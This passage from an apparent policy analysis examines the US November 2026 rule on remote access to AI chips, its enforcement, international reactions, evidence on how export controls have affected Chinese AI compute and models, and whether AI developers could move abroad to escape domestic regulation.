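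The remote access rule comes close to requiring the identity checks that two presidents ordered for American cloud companies. BIS never finished the rule that would have put those orders into effect. The new rule also covers foreign data centers, which the 2024 proposal did not. In 2009 BIS told a provider that it did not need to ask about nationality. A provider with fewer than about 750 H100s can still mostly follow that advice. Unless it linked its data center to others, it could not exceed the threshold even by renting every chip to a Chinese customer.

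The license requirement still depends on knowledge, so a data center that asked for ownership records and received skillful forgeries may have a defense.

### What BIS can enforce

BIS has never had many people for this work, and in recent years it has stationed only about a dozen export control officers abroad, some responsible for whole regions. They cannot enter a building in Malaysia on their own authority. When American officials checked on Megaspeed in Singapore in 2025, they went with local police. An inspector who gets in can compare the servers' serial numbers with the seller's records but cannot see who is renting the servers. Nvidia's tracking software has a similar limitation.

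Evidence of a forbidden rental is more likely to come from contracts, payment records, former employees and journalists, who uncovered the best-known deals so far. ECRA allows up to 20 years in prison for willful violations, but prosecutors would often have trouble arresting the managers of a foreign data center, as the fugitives in the Super Micro case show.

BIS also has to process the applications. It expected only about 100 extra a year from its January policy on chips for China. The November rule adds applications from buyers in five countries if they have no American parent company, and from existing data centers that want to keep large Chinese customers. The data centers all face the same deadline in February. If BIS can't answer them in time, the deadline will in effect be a ban.

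The rule's main strength is control over the supply of chips. A company that rents out computing power has to buy new chips every year or two, because customers move to faster ones, and few suppliers offer anything comparable to Nvidia's products. A data center with many customers would be foolish to risk its future deliveries for one Chinese contract. The threat of losing supply is less effective against a firm set up to serve a single Chinese client, because that firm could run its existing chips until they wear out and a new firm could place the next order.

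BIS also tries to deal with this by putting pressure on governments. It announced in the rule that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status for the country in the export control system, and may put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily cut off their supplies. Import restrictions would need a different legal basis, because ECRA regulates exports, but BIS can take the other measures under its own powers. Singapore is in an awkward position because its prosecutions so far depend on false statements to suppliers. Its prosecutors could not bring that kind of case against a company that openly rents chips to a Chinese developer, because the company has defrauded nobody.

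### A rule by Treasury and the National Security Council

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defense policy, wrote the rule and instructed BIS to issue it. Other departments regularly comment on BIS's drafts, but agencies don't normally credit others with writing their regulations. Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

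Officials were fighting about China policy at the time. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes criticism of Commerce Secretary Lutnick's oversight of chip exports and White House discussions about whether to replace him. Treasury Secretary Bessent had said publicly that four agencies wanted to put Megaspeed on the trade blacklist but that Commerce, which was in charge, did not. Trump was asked about the dispute on the day BIS released the rule. He said that one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and called both views acceptable. He also said he had no plans to replace Lutnick.

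The statement may have been Commerce's way of distancing itself from a policy it had resisted, or a concession that let Treasury claim the credit. Shortly beforehand, The Information had reported that Commerce was finalizing the rule. The report is consistent with the announcement, because Commerce could have been finishing a text that others had drafted.

Who wrote the first draft probably makes no legal difference, since BIS issued the rule in its own name and under its own statute, but it could matter in practice. BIS decides on license applications, answers public comments and investigates violations, and case-by-case review gives it wide discretion. Officials who disliked the rule could approve most applications without amending it.

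### Reactions

China objected the day after BIS released the rule. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Beijing usually uses "long-arm jurisdiction" for American laws that bind companies in third countries. The term fits this rule better than most, since a Malaysian firm may now need Washington's permission to serve a Chinese client on chips made in Taiwan. The commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed. It threatened countermeasures should Washington "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry named a specific measure.

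Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Reuters noted that Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level talks with Beijing, so the rule may have been partly a bargaining position. The government had traded away such a measure before, in November 2025, when it suspended for a year a new export rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies as part of a truce with China.

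In Washington, supporters of tighter controls welcomed the rule. Representative Moolenaar said it showed the country was serious about closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters it would affect China much more than adding a single company to the Entity List. She also thought the Megaspeed affair had damaged the case for selling chips to China, because Nvidia and Jensen Huang had been the main advocates of those sales. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a few days before BIS released the rule.

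Koren's comparison is persuasive because a blacklisted company can often continue under another name, while the new control applies to every data center with enough Chinese business. But its effect will depend on the licenses BIS grants. The rule also came late for those who wanted to stop the rentals. Reuters reported that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips had gone to data centers used by Chinese AI companies in the 18 months after the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

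Nvidia, which had loudly fought the Diffusion Rule, declined to comment on this rule. It had reasons to keep quiet, because its former chief executive was in a scandal and the government was investigating one of its largest customers in Southeast Asia. The rule is also easier for Nvidia to accept, since it sets no national limits and lets American cloud companies keep buying chips for the five listed countries without a license.

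AsiaOne published no response from those countries' governments. It quoted only one cloud company, Megaspeed, which said it complied with all applicable laws but did not comment on the new requirements. Cloud companies from the five countries could lose the most, because they now need licenses that their American competitors do not. Their lawyers have until January to press for a higher threshold or clearer rules on counting customers.

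BIS does not appear to have changed the rule by December 6. *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries* (Gonzalez, 2026), published on December 3, mentions no amendment in its summary. The 90-day period for existing services had not ended, so no data center had yet had to choose between getting a license, giving up its Chinese customers and losing its supply of new chips.

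## What the controls have done to Chinese AI

The November 2026 rule is too new to have measurable effects, but BIS had already restricted China's access to advanced chips for four years. The effects of those restrictions are hard to judge because a control can change one outcome without changing another. Chinese companies may buy fewer chips and still gain computing power by renting chips abroad or making their own. A laboratory with far less computing power than its rivals may train a model nearly as good as theirs but lack the chips to run it for many users. Outsiders know least about what the Chinese military can do with AI.

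### What American officials said they wanted

In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip controls, Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". BIS gave narrower, military reasons in the rule itself and has cited weapons and intelligence again in most of its later rules. American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, writes that limiting adversaries' computing power began as an issue of technological competition and has become a national security priority. The published rules don't really support this, since BIS was already citing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles in 2022. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls were never primarily about chips and that their real target is advanced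 AI.

Other officials have described different aims. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was a fool's errand and that investment at home mattered more. Her successor, Howard Lutnick, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology. The conditions BIS put on H200 sales in January 2026 were meant to keep China's computing capability from exceeding America's.

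Whether the controls have worked depends heavily on which of these standards one applies. The January 2026 standard is easy to meet, because China is far from overtaking the United States in computing power. Every smuggled server is a partial failure by Sullivan's standard. No administration has said it wanted to stop ordinary Chinese people from using AI, and BIS exempted shopping and video recommendations from its latest rule.

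### How much computing power is in China

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the growth of AI, maps where chips end up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch works mainly from customs records, which is possible because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Counted by number of chips, China's share is about 18 percent. The average chip there is therefore only a little more than half as powerful as the world average:

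10 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.56

Dan Wang's *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, 2026) also gives a ratio of about seven to one between the two countries.

These figures show where chips are, not who uses them. A cluster in Osaka counts as Japanese even if Tencent rents most of it. Customs records alone also miss the chips Huawei has made in China, and may count a server as Malaysian after smugglers have taken it to China. The error from smuggling could be large. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, or roughly a million H100s if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) gives a far smaller amount, but covers only one route in 2024 and 2025. China's real share is probably above 10 percent. Even so, an error of a million H100s would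 not close a gap of this size, since the largest American data center alone holds more than that.

### Huawei's production

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that it will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Each chip is also much weaker. Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, has about one seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei will therefore produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Somala and Bye expect it to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

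The main reason is manufacturing. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC because export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese versions of these machines until after 2030. In the meantime, Huawei can make its chips larger, which leads to more defects, or design them for calculations with shorter numbers. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, but its AI chips won't have this before 2030, about two years after Nvidia's. Huawei can also wire more chips together. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, though chips at opposite ends of such a large system exchange data more slowly.

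Memory is another constraint. BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. In September 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that China's main producer, CXMT, would make enough of it in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. If Somala and Bye's figure of 1.5 million chips is right, Huawei has found much more memory than that, either in its stockpile or from its own production, which it announced in September 2025.

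Huawei's sales so far also overstate what Chinese factories can do. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processors for Huawei, which ordered them through other companies despite American controls. A 910C contains two processors, so they were enough for about a million chips before losses in packaging. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000.

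The best evidence of how much computing power these chips provide in total comes from a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in operation, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the servers could draw, then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably installed. They know of only two other Chinese sites that are likely to match it. Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

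Horinger also notes that the two rented clusters journalists uncovered in Jakarta and Osaka are equivalent to about 40,000 H100s, half the computing power of one of China's largest domestic sites.

### Shortages at Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers have complained about access to chips for years. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told an interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In February 2025, DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new payments for its programming interface because it didn't have enough servers to meet demand. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power.

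Large companies describe the same problem. In November 2025 Tencent told investors that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because of the supply of AI chips. Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that American laboratories put enormous computing power into research on the next generation, while his own side used most of what it had just to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American laboratories within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

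Chinese developers' complaints about chip shortages are somewhat credible, even though a developer whose model has fallen behind has an obvious reason to blame the chips. Some of them were speaking to investors, who don't like to hear about shortages, and Beijing would rather hear that domestic chips are good enough. The complaints are also specific, and mostly concern experiments and service to customers, which require chips all year round.

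### How far behind the models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between closed and open models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score on an index that combines several tests. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3, when the leading closed model scored 368, the gap had grown to 93 days only because another 29 days had passed.

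In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap twice as long. It used Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, on which the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Most of the difference between the two results seems to come from Epoch AI's focus on cybersecurity. On Epoch's general index, open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, close to Raschka's figure, so they are probably weaker in cybersecurity than in other areas. Timing also contributes, because Epoch published its cybersecurity figure before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

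The estimated lag can depend as much on the choice of tests as on the choice of subject. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind closed ones on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, or train on them by accident, so the longer lag may be closer to what a user would notice. All these comparisons also leave out American laboratories' unreleased models. But Chinese companies have closed models too, and if one of them is better than Kimi, the gap between the countries is smaller than the gap between open and closed models.

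The measurements also differ on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. In Raschka's data, it shrank from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of R1. Epoch AI's current average is four months, up from three in an earlier estimate. The evidence is too weak to say that American controls have widened the gap or that China is closing it.

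Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. The reason, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, is that Chinese laboratories had relied on smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, and Washington and the American laboratories moved against all three in the same month. Nobody can check this forecast until the Chinese laboratories release models trained under the new conditions.

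### Use of AI, and the military

Chip controls have not kept AI from spreading in China. The country's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about twice as many as six months earlier. Abroad, the controls hardly limit the use of Chinese models, because anyone can download Kimi or Qwen and run it on unrestricted Nvidia chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and clouds help these models spread.

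There is little good evidence on whether the controls have limited China's military capability, although this is the aim BIS has cited most often. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records. It found that the armed forces were adopting DeepSeek's models, and that researchers linked to the military had used Nvidia's A100, which BIS has controlled since 2022. Some of those chips may have arrived before the controls took effect. Such records show what military institutes want to buy, but they contain very little information about whether the resulting systems work.

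Cybersecurity is the military field in which outsiders can test a model directly. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 fixes for Firefox that had been published but had not yet reached the browser's more than 200 million users. Without human help, the model identified the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The same attempt on Google's Chrome failed. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, has been on the Entity List since January 2025, when it was called Zhipu.

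A Chinese model may be six or seven months behind American models and still be good enough to break into widely used software. This weakens the argument that the controls are needed because Chinese models are dangerous, since the delay helps only if defenders use those months to fix the vulnerabilities that American models can already find.

### What American companies lost

Nvidia has borne most of the visible commercial cost. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, it earned about $17 billion in China and Hong Kong, 13 percent of its revenue. When the government required a license for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments, and it expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. In October, Jensen Huang said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Yet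 Nvidia's total revenue grew by 65 percent in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, to about $216 billion. As long as other customers buy every chip Nvidia can get made, it loses much less money than it would have earned from the missing Chinese sales.

Beijing caused part of the loss. In July 2025, just after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales to China again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. In November, Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centers to remove foreign AI chips. Hart (2026) writes in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when licenses are available, and blames the controls for this. Buyers who have lost access to a supplier several times have good reason to look for another, but China was subsidizing its own chip industry long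 before 2022, and the controls can't explain why officials told companies to turn down chips that were on offer.

Crosignani and colleagues (2024) estimated some of the costs with a stronger method. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, they compared American companies that supplied newly blacklisted Chinese customers with similar companies that did not. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value and became less profitable. The comparison is fairly convincing evidence that the restrictions caused the losses. However, the paper covers blacklistings in many industries, mostly before the AI chip controls, and does not measure the effects on Chinese AI.

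### What China would have built anyway

Measuring the effect of the controls requires an estimate of how much computing power China would have had without them. Epoch's data on chip locations start in 2022, the year the controls began, so they can't be used to compare China's position before and after. Other countries provide a rough comparison. If the United States received 72 percent of new computing power and China 10 percent, the rest of the world received 18 percent, including rich allies that could buy as many chips as they liked. China's share isn't obviously low by comparison, but few of those countries have a technology industry comparable to China's, so China might well have bought several times as much without the controls.

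Money is the main rival explanation. Brookings, another think tank, attributes the shortage at Chinese laboratories to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Per company and year, that is a ratio of about nine to one:

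(650 ÷ 4) ÷ (53 ÷ 3) ≈ 9

The two explanations are hard to separate, though. Tencent cut its spending because it couldn't get chips, so some of the apparent lack of capital is an effect of the controls. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also treats the long-term future of open models as mainly a question of economics, because developers need revenue to fund their next investment.

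Stockpiles and loopholes delay the effect of export controls. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s, which BIS did not restrict until October 2023. R1's success in January 2025 was therefore limited evidence of whether the tighter limits would work, though it did show how much a good team could do with few chips. Greater efficiency does not necessarily cancel out the controls, because rivals can adopt the same methods. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that new methods leak quickly between the two countries and that finding them takes computing power for experiments, so a laboratory with fewer chips discovers fewer methods.

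Copying makes the gap between models especially hard to interpret. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, had collected more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. If a laboratory can train on a rival's answers, its lag partly reflects how long copying takes. It could stay three months behind for years with a fraction of the rival's computing power, then suddenly fall further behind if the rival blocked its access.

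American policy has also changed too often to allow a clean test of the controls' effects. The government reversed itself on chip sales to China several times in 2025 alone, while Chinese companies were renting newer chips abroad. Any Chinese laboratory that released a model in 2026 probably trained it on chips obtained under several versions of the rules.

### A model of two possible policies

No published study appears to isolate the controls' past effect on Chinese AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, is the most detailed recent attempt to quantify the controls' effect, but it covers the future. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms under two scenarios. In one, Trump makes a deal and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud companies.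 In the other, the US government blocks remote access and smuggling and withdraws H200 licenses.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deal with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium estimates that the 2027 gap would be about sixfold without strict enforcement. Strict enforcement would double it within a year or so, which is a large effect for a policy many people consider futile. By 2030, China's own chip production would matter as much as any US policy.

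This calculation helps show which of its assumptions matter, but it can't confirm that enforcement would succeed, because the second scenario assumes it would. Rhodium thinks a mixed outcome between the two scenarios is more likely. The calculation covers only computing power and doesn't estimate how many months a 12-fold gap would add to the lag between Chinese and US models.

### The case for tightening

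Anthropic argues that the United States can lock in its lead by 2028 if it tightens the controls on chips and stops Chinese laboratories from copying American models. It attributes the strength of Chinese models to loopholes in the controls and to copying, and warns that the opportunity will not last. Rhodium describes a more urgent version of the argument, common among advocates of tighter controls, in which AI will take over much of the work of building its successors within months, and this could give whoever is ahead then a decisive lead. Some of these advocates also want American laboratories to slow down for safety, but believe that the country can safely do so only if China slows down as well.

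The data on computing power support this camp. Huawei is far behind, in large part because of the controls on chipmaking equipment. The obvious objection is that the gap between models is small. The reply that China has kept up through loopholes is plausible, because the loopholes were large, but it lets the theory fit almost any result, since a small gap would mean the controls leaked and a large one would mean they worked. A fair test is now possible. If BIS enforces the November rule and American laboratories stop the copying, Chinese models should fall clearly further behind during 2027. If they instead stay three or four months behind, it will be much harder to argue that computing power determines which country leads in AI.

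### The case that the controls work slowly

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the controls have substantially slowed China's progress, even though officials repeatedly acted too late. It says people should look for the effect in China's overall capacity to run experiments, develop new products and serve users, rather than in single training runs. On this view, a government can limit that overall capacity but can hardly stop a determined country from gathering enough chips for one training run.

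Horinger makes a good test of this argument. Suppose Huawei used the entire campus to train a single model for 90 days, at 40 percent of its theoretical speed. At 16 bits an H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second, so the total would be:

81,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 operations

That is more than twice the threshold for the largest models in Biden's 2023 order. One Chinese campus with Chinese chips is therefore enough for a very large training run, but the run would occupy the whole campus for those three months, and China has few sites like it. This is consistent with Justin Lin's complaint about serving customers and with DeepSeek's shortage of servers.

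This account agrees best with the evidence, though partly because it predicts so little. RAND judges that China's progress slowed substantially, but without a comparison it is hard to say by how much. Skeptics can also question how much the delay matters. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, written when the government stopped sales of the H20, accepts that such measures might gain time but argues that the country should use it for research, education and attracting talent. Pensalwar (2026), in *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, likewise urges Congress to go beyond the controls. Defenders can answer that even a few months are valuable in such a fast-moving field. That is true for a company selling a product or patching its software, but less clear for weapons programs, which take years.

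### The case that the controls backfire

Jensen Huang and his allies argue that tighter controls push China toward self-reliance and give up the chance to keep it dependent on American chips. China shows signs of such a shift. According to Hart, DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data center in Inner Mongolia. These would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100s at the conversion rate Somala and Bye use for the Ascend 950. Hart also reports that the government is targeting 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion in planned investment. That capacity would be equivalent to about 10 million H100s if officials are counting 16-bit operations.

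However, Huawei is limited by supply rather than demand. If it can already sell every chip that SMIC makes, more orders raise its profits but not its output until SMIC gets better machines, which the same export controls restrict. Beijing has also discouraged purchases of the H20, which is another problem for the argument.

Huang's supporters can reply that the damage comes later, because Huawei can spend the extra revenue on research and engineers who have learned to use its software will not easily go back. Rhodium's figures put the gap in 2030 at five times both under a deal with slow growth in Chinese production and under strict enforcement with fast growth. If enforcement itself caused the fast growth, the United States would be no further ahead in 2030 than if it had made the deal, and it would have given up the sales. It would still have had a much larger lead in the years before 2030,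 which matter most to people who expect AI to start building its own successors soon.

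## Whether developers move abroad to escape domestic rules

Huang warns about customers turning away from American technology. Opponents of AI regulation often make a similar argument about developers, who they say will move their work abroad, or "offshore" it, if the rules at home become too burdensome. A company can offshore a training run, a model's weights, the service it sells, or its legal seat. These moves vary enormously in cost, and many of the rules a developer might want to escape would still apply afterwards.

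### Rules about places and rules about markets

Some rules apply only to work done inside the country, so a developer can avoid them by training a model elsewhere. Copyright law is the clearest example in AI. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion, but in 2025 it dropped its main claim about the model's training because it could not show that any of the training had happened in Britain.

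Most laws written for AI work differently. The EU's AI Act covers anyone who offers an AI model or system in the EU, and providers elsewhere if their system's output is meant to be used in the EU. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might get around the act, points out that lawmakers included the output clause to prevent circumvention. The act also addresses the copyright gap by requiring any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, regardless of where it trained the model.

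California's SB 53 applies to any person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. It puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, the law is not explicitly limited to developers based in California, and the state is expected to enforce it against companies that sell their products there. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this wording could help the law survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far a state can regulate business elsewhere.

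American chip controls depend mainly on how a manufacturer made the chip, so they cover an H100 in Malaysia as well as one in Texas.

| Rule | What brings a company under it | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright law on training | Copying works in the country | Train elsewhere |
| EU AI Act | Offering models in the EU, or output meant for use there | Give up European customers |
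| SB 53 | Training a large enough model, probably with some business in California | Give up Californian business |
| RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a model in New York | Keep the model out of New York |
| US chip controls | Using chips made with American technology | Find other chips |

Rules based on a company's nationality are less stable. A Chinese company can't get around BIS's headquarters test by opening a branch in Singapore, but it might be able to by moving the whole group's headquarters and ultimate parent there. Several Chinese founders have tried something like this.

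### What each move would cost

A developer can move a training run fairly easily if it can find the chips. Suppose it trains a model with 10^26 operations on rented H100s, using 16-bit numbers and 40 percent of the chips' theoretical speed:

10^26 ÷ (990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 70 million chip-hours

At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million. If a foreign data center charges 10 percent more, the move adds $14 million. Text training data is easy to send, since 15 trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes, which a fast connection can transfer in less than a day. Video takes far more space. The developer would escape copyright claims that depend on where it copied the works, as well as any future law on training within the country. It would still be subject to SB 53, which has no exception for training abroad, and to the AI Act once it offered the model in Europe.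 SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so even a company that wanted to ignore the law would save little by paying $14 million to train elsewhere.

Weights are the easiest thing to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in about 13 minutes. But a company in San Francisco would have the same duties even if it kept a copy in Dublin. The copy would mainly be useful to a developer that feared losing access to its American servers. BIS repealed its separate classification for model weights in November 2026, although it could still restrict a particular company's models by letter, as it did in June. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so moving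 weights abroad is hardly an issue for open models.

A company could move its service abroad by running its model on foreign servers. An answer from Dublin reaches New York in less than a tenth of a second, a delay that hardly matters for a chatbot. But the company would need enough chips abroad for all its users, and the laws of the customers' own country would still apply. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating the use of finished models, a country's rules bind foreign providers only if they sell or operate there, and a determined actor can relocate instead of complying. This is a realistic worry about a small provider with no assets in the European Union, which can ignore a fine from Brussels. A large developer can't ignore the fine without losing its European customers and offices.

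Moving the company's seat is the most drastic step. American tax law generally still treats a company as American after it moves its legal home abroad if its old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new foreign parent. The company would also lose its exemption from the November 2026 license requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. It would escape some duties that apply to US persons, but its American employees would not. Its obligations under the AI Act and SB 53 would stay the same as long as it kept its customers.

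### How Washington could keep a developer at home

A company that wanted to escape American control completely would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could block most of this without asking Congress. Taking chips out of the country is an export even if the company still owns them, so BIS can require a license. The president could also use IEEPA to freeze the company's assets or forbid most of the deals it would need in order to leave, and American banks and cloud providers would have to comply.

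A company that left anyway would need new chips, and the government could press manufacturers not to supply them by threatening to cut off the manufacturers' access to American equipment. Redwood accepts that individuals could probably leave with their private money, but thinks the company would fall behind competitors unless it was already extremely far ahead.

The existing rules would not stop a gradual move. In December 2026, a developer can generally send H100s to its own data center in Ireland without a license. To stop the move, BIS would have to change the rules or write to the company. A slow departure would give it plenty of time to respond, since the June directive gave Anthropic only about 90 minutes to comply. The IEEPA part of the argument is less certain, because a company might persuade a court that its own decision to leave is not the foreign threat the statute requires. Redwood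 expects a broad interpretation of the statute, and thinks the ruling against Trump's tariffs would not help the company because it concerned taxes rather than outright restrictions.

Redwood argues that a government that allows Nvidia to sell chips to China would still stop an American laboratory from moving to Canada, because Nvidia's profits and jobs stay in the United States when it exports, while a departing developer takes them with it. The government can also stop chip exports later, but it can hardly force a company to come back. This argument is convincing for a sudden departure by a leading company, but less so for a small startup, whose departure officials might not notice or care about. It remains untested, since no leading American developer appears to have tried to leave.

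### Customers who switch instead

Export controls could keep developers in the United States and still drive foreign customers away. But customers who want other chips have few alternative suppliers, because Huawei's output is small and US export law also covers chips from nearly all other advanced factories.

Switching models is much easier than moving abroad, because anyone can download a Chinese model that is only a few months behind the best American ones. When Anthropic switched off Fable in June, a company in Toronto lost access because of a dispute it had no part in. A model on its own servers would have kept running. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes the spread of Chinese models abroad to lower prices and improving capabilities, so export controls are at most one cause. There seems to be no good count of customers who switched because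 of the directive. But a rule that makes access to American models unreliable probably loses the United States more customers than one that makes its chips harder to buy.

### Threats to leave Europe and California

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply with the planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company has since opened several European offices, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Earlier in 2023, OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT users in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to the service, but it changed its privacy practices and restored access about four weeks later.

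Companies have withheld or delayed particular products in Europe. In 2024 Meta decided not to offer its new Llama models that process images there, citing unpredictable regulation. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after the US launch. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a paper on why organizations abandon AI systems, uses the term "regulatory flight" for decisions not to develop technology in regions with stricter rules. Such decisions can harm Europeans, who get products late or not at all, but they differ from offshoring because Meta and Google already did most of this work in the United States and gave up only some sales.

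In August 2024, OpenAI warned that the California bill SB 1047 could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that moving would not help because the bill covered every developer doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so no one could observe what the companies would have done.

The legislature then passed SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as a set of disclosure and transparency duties. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped mandatory independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. No leading developer appears to have left California because of the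 law.

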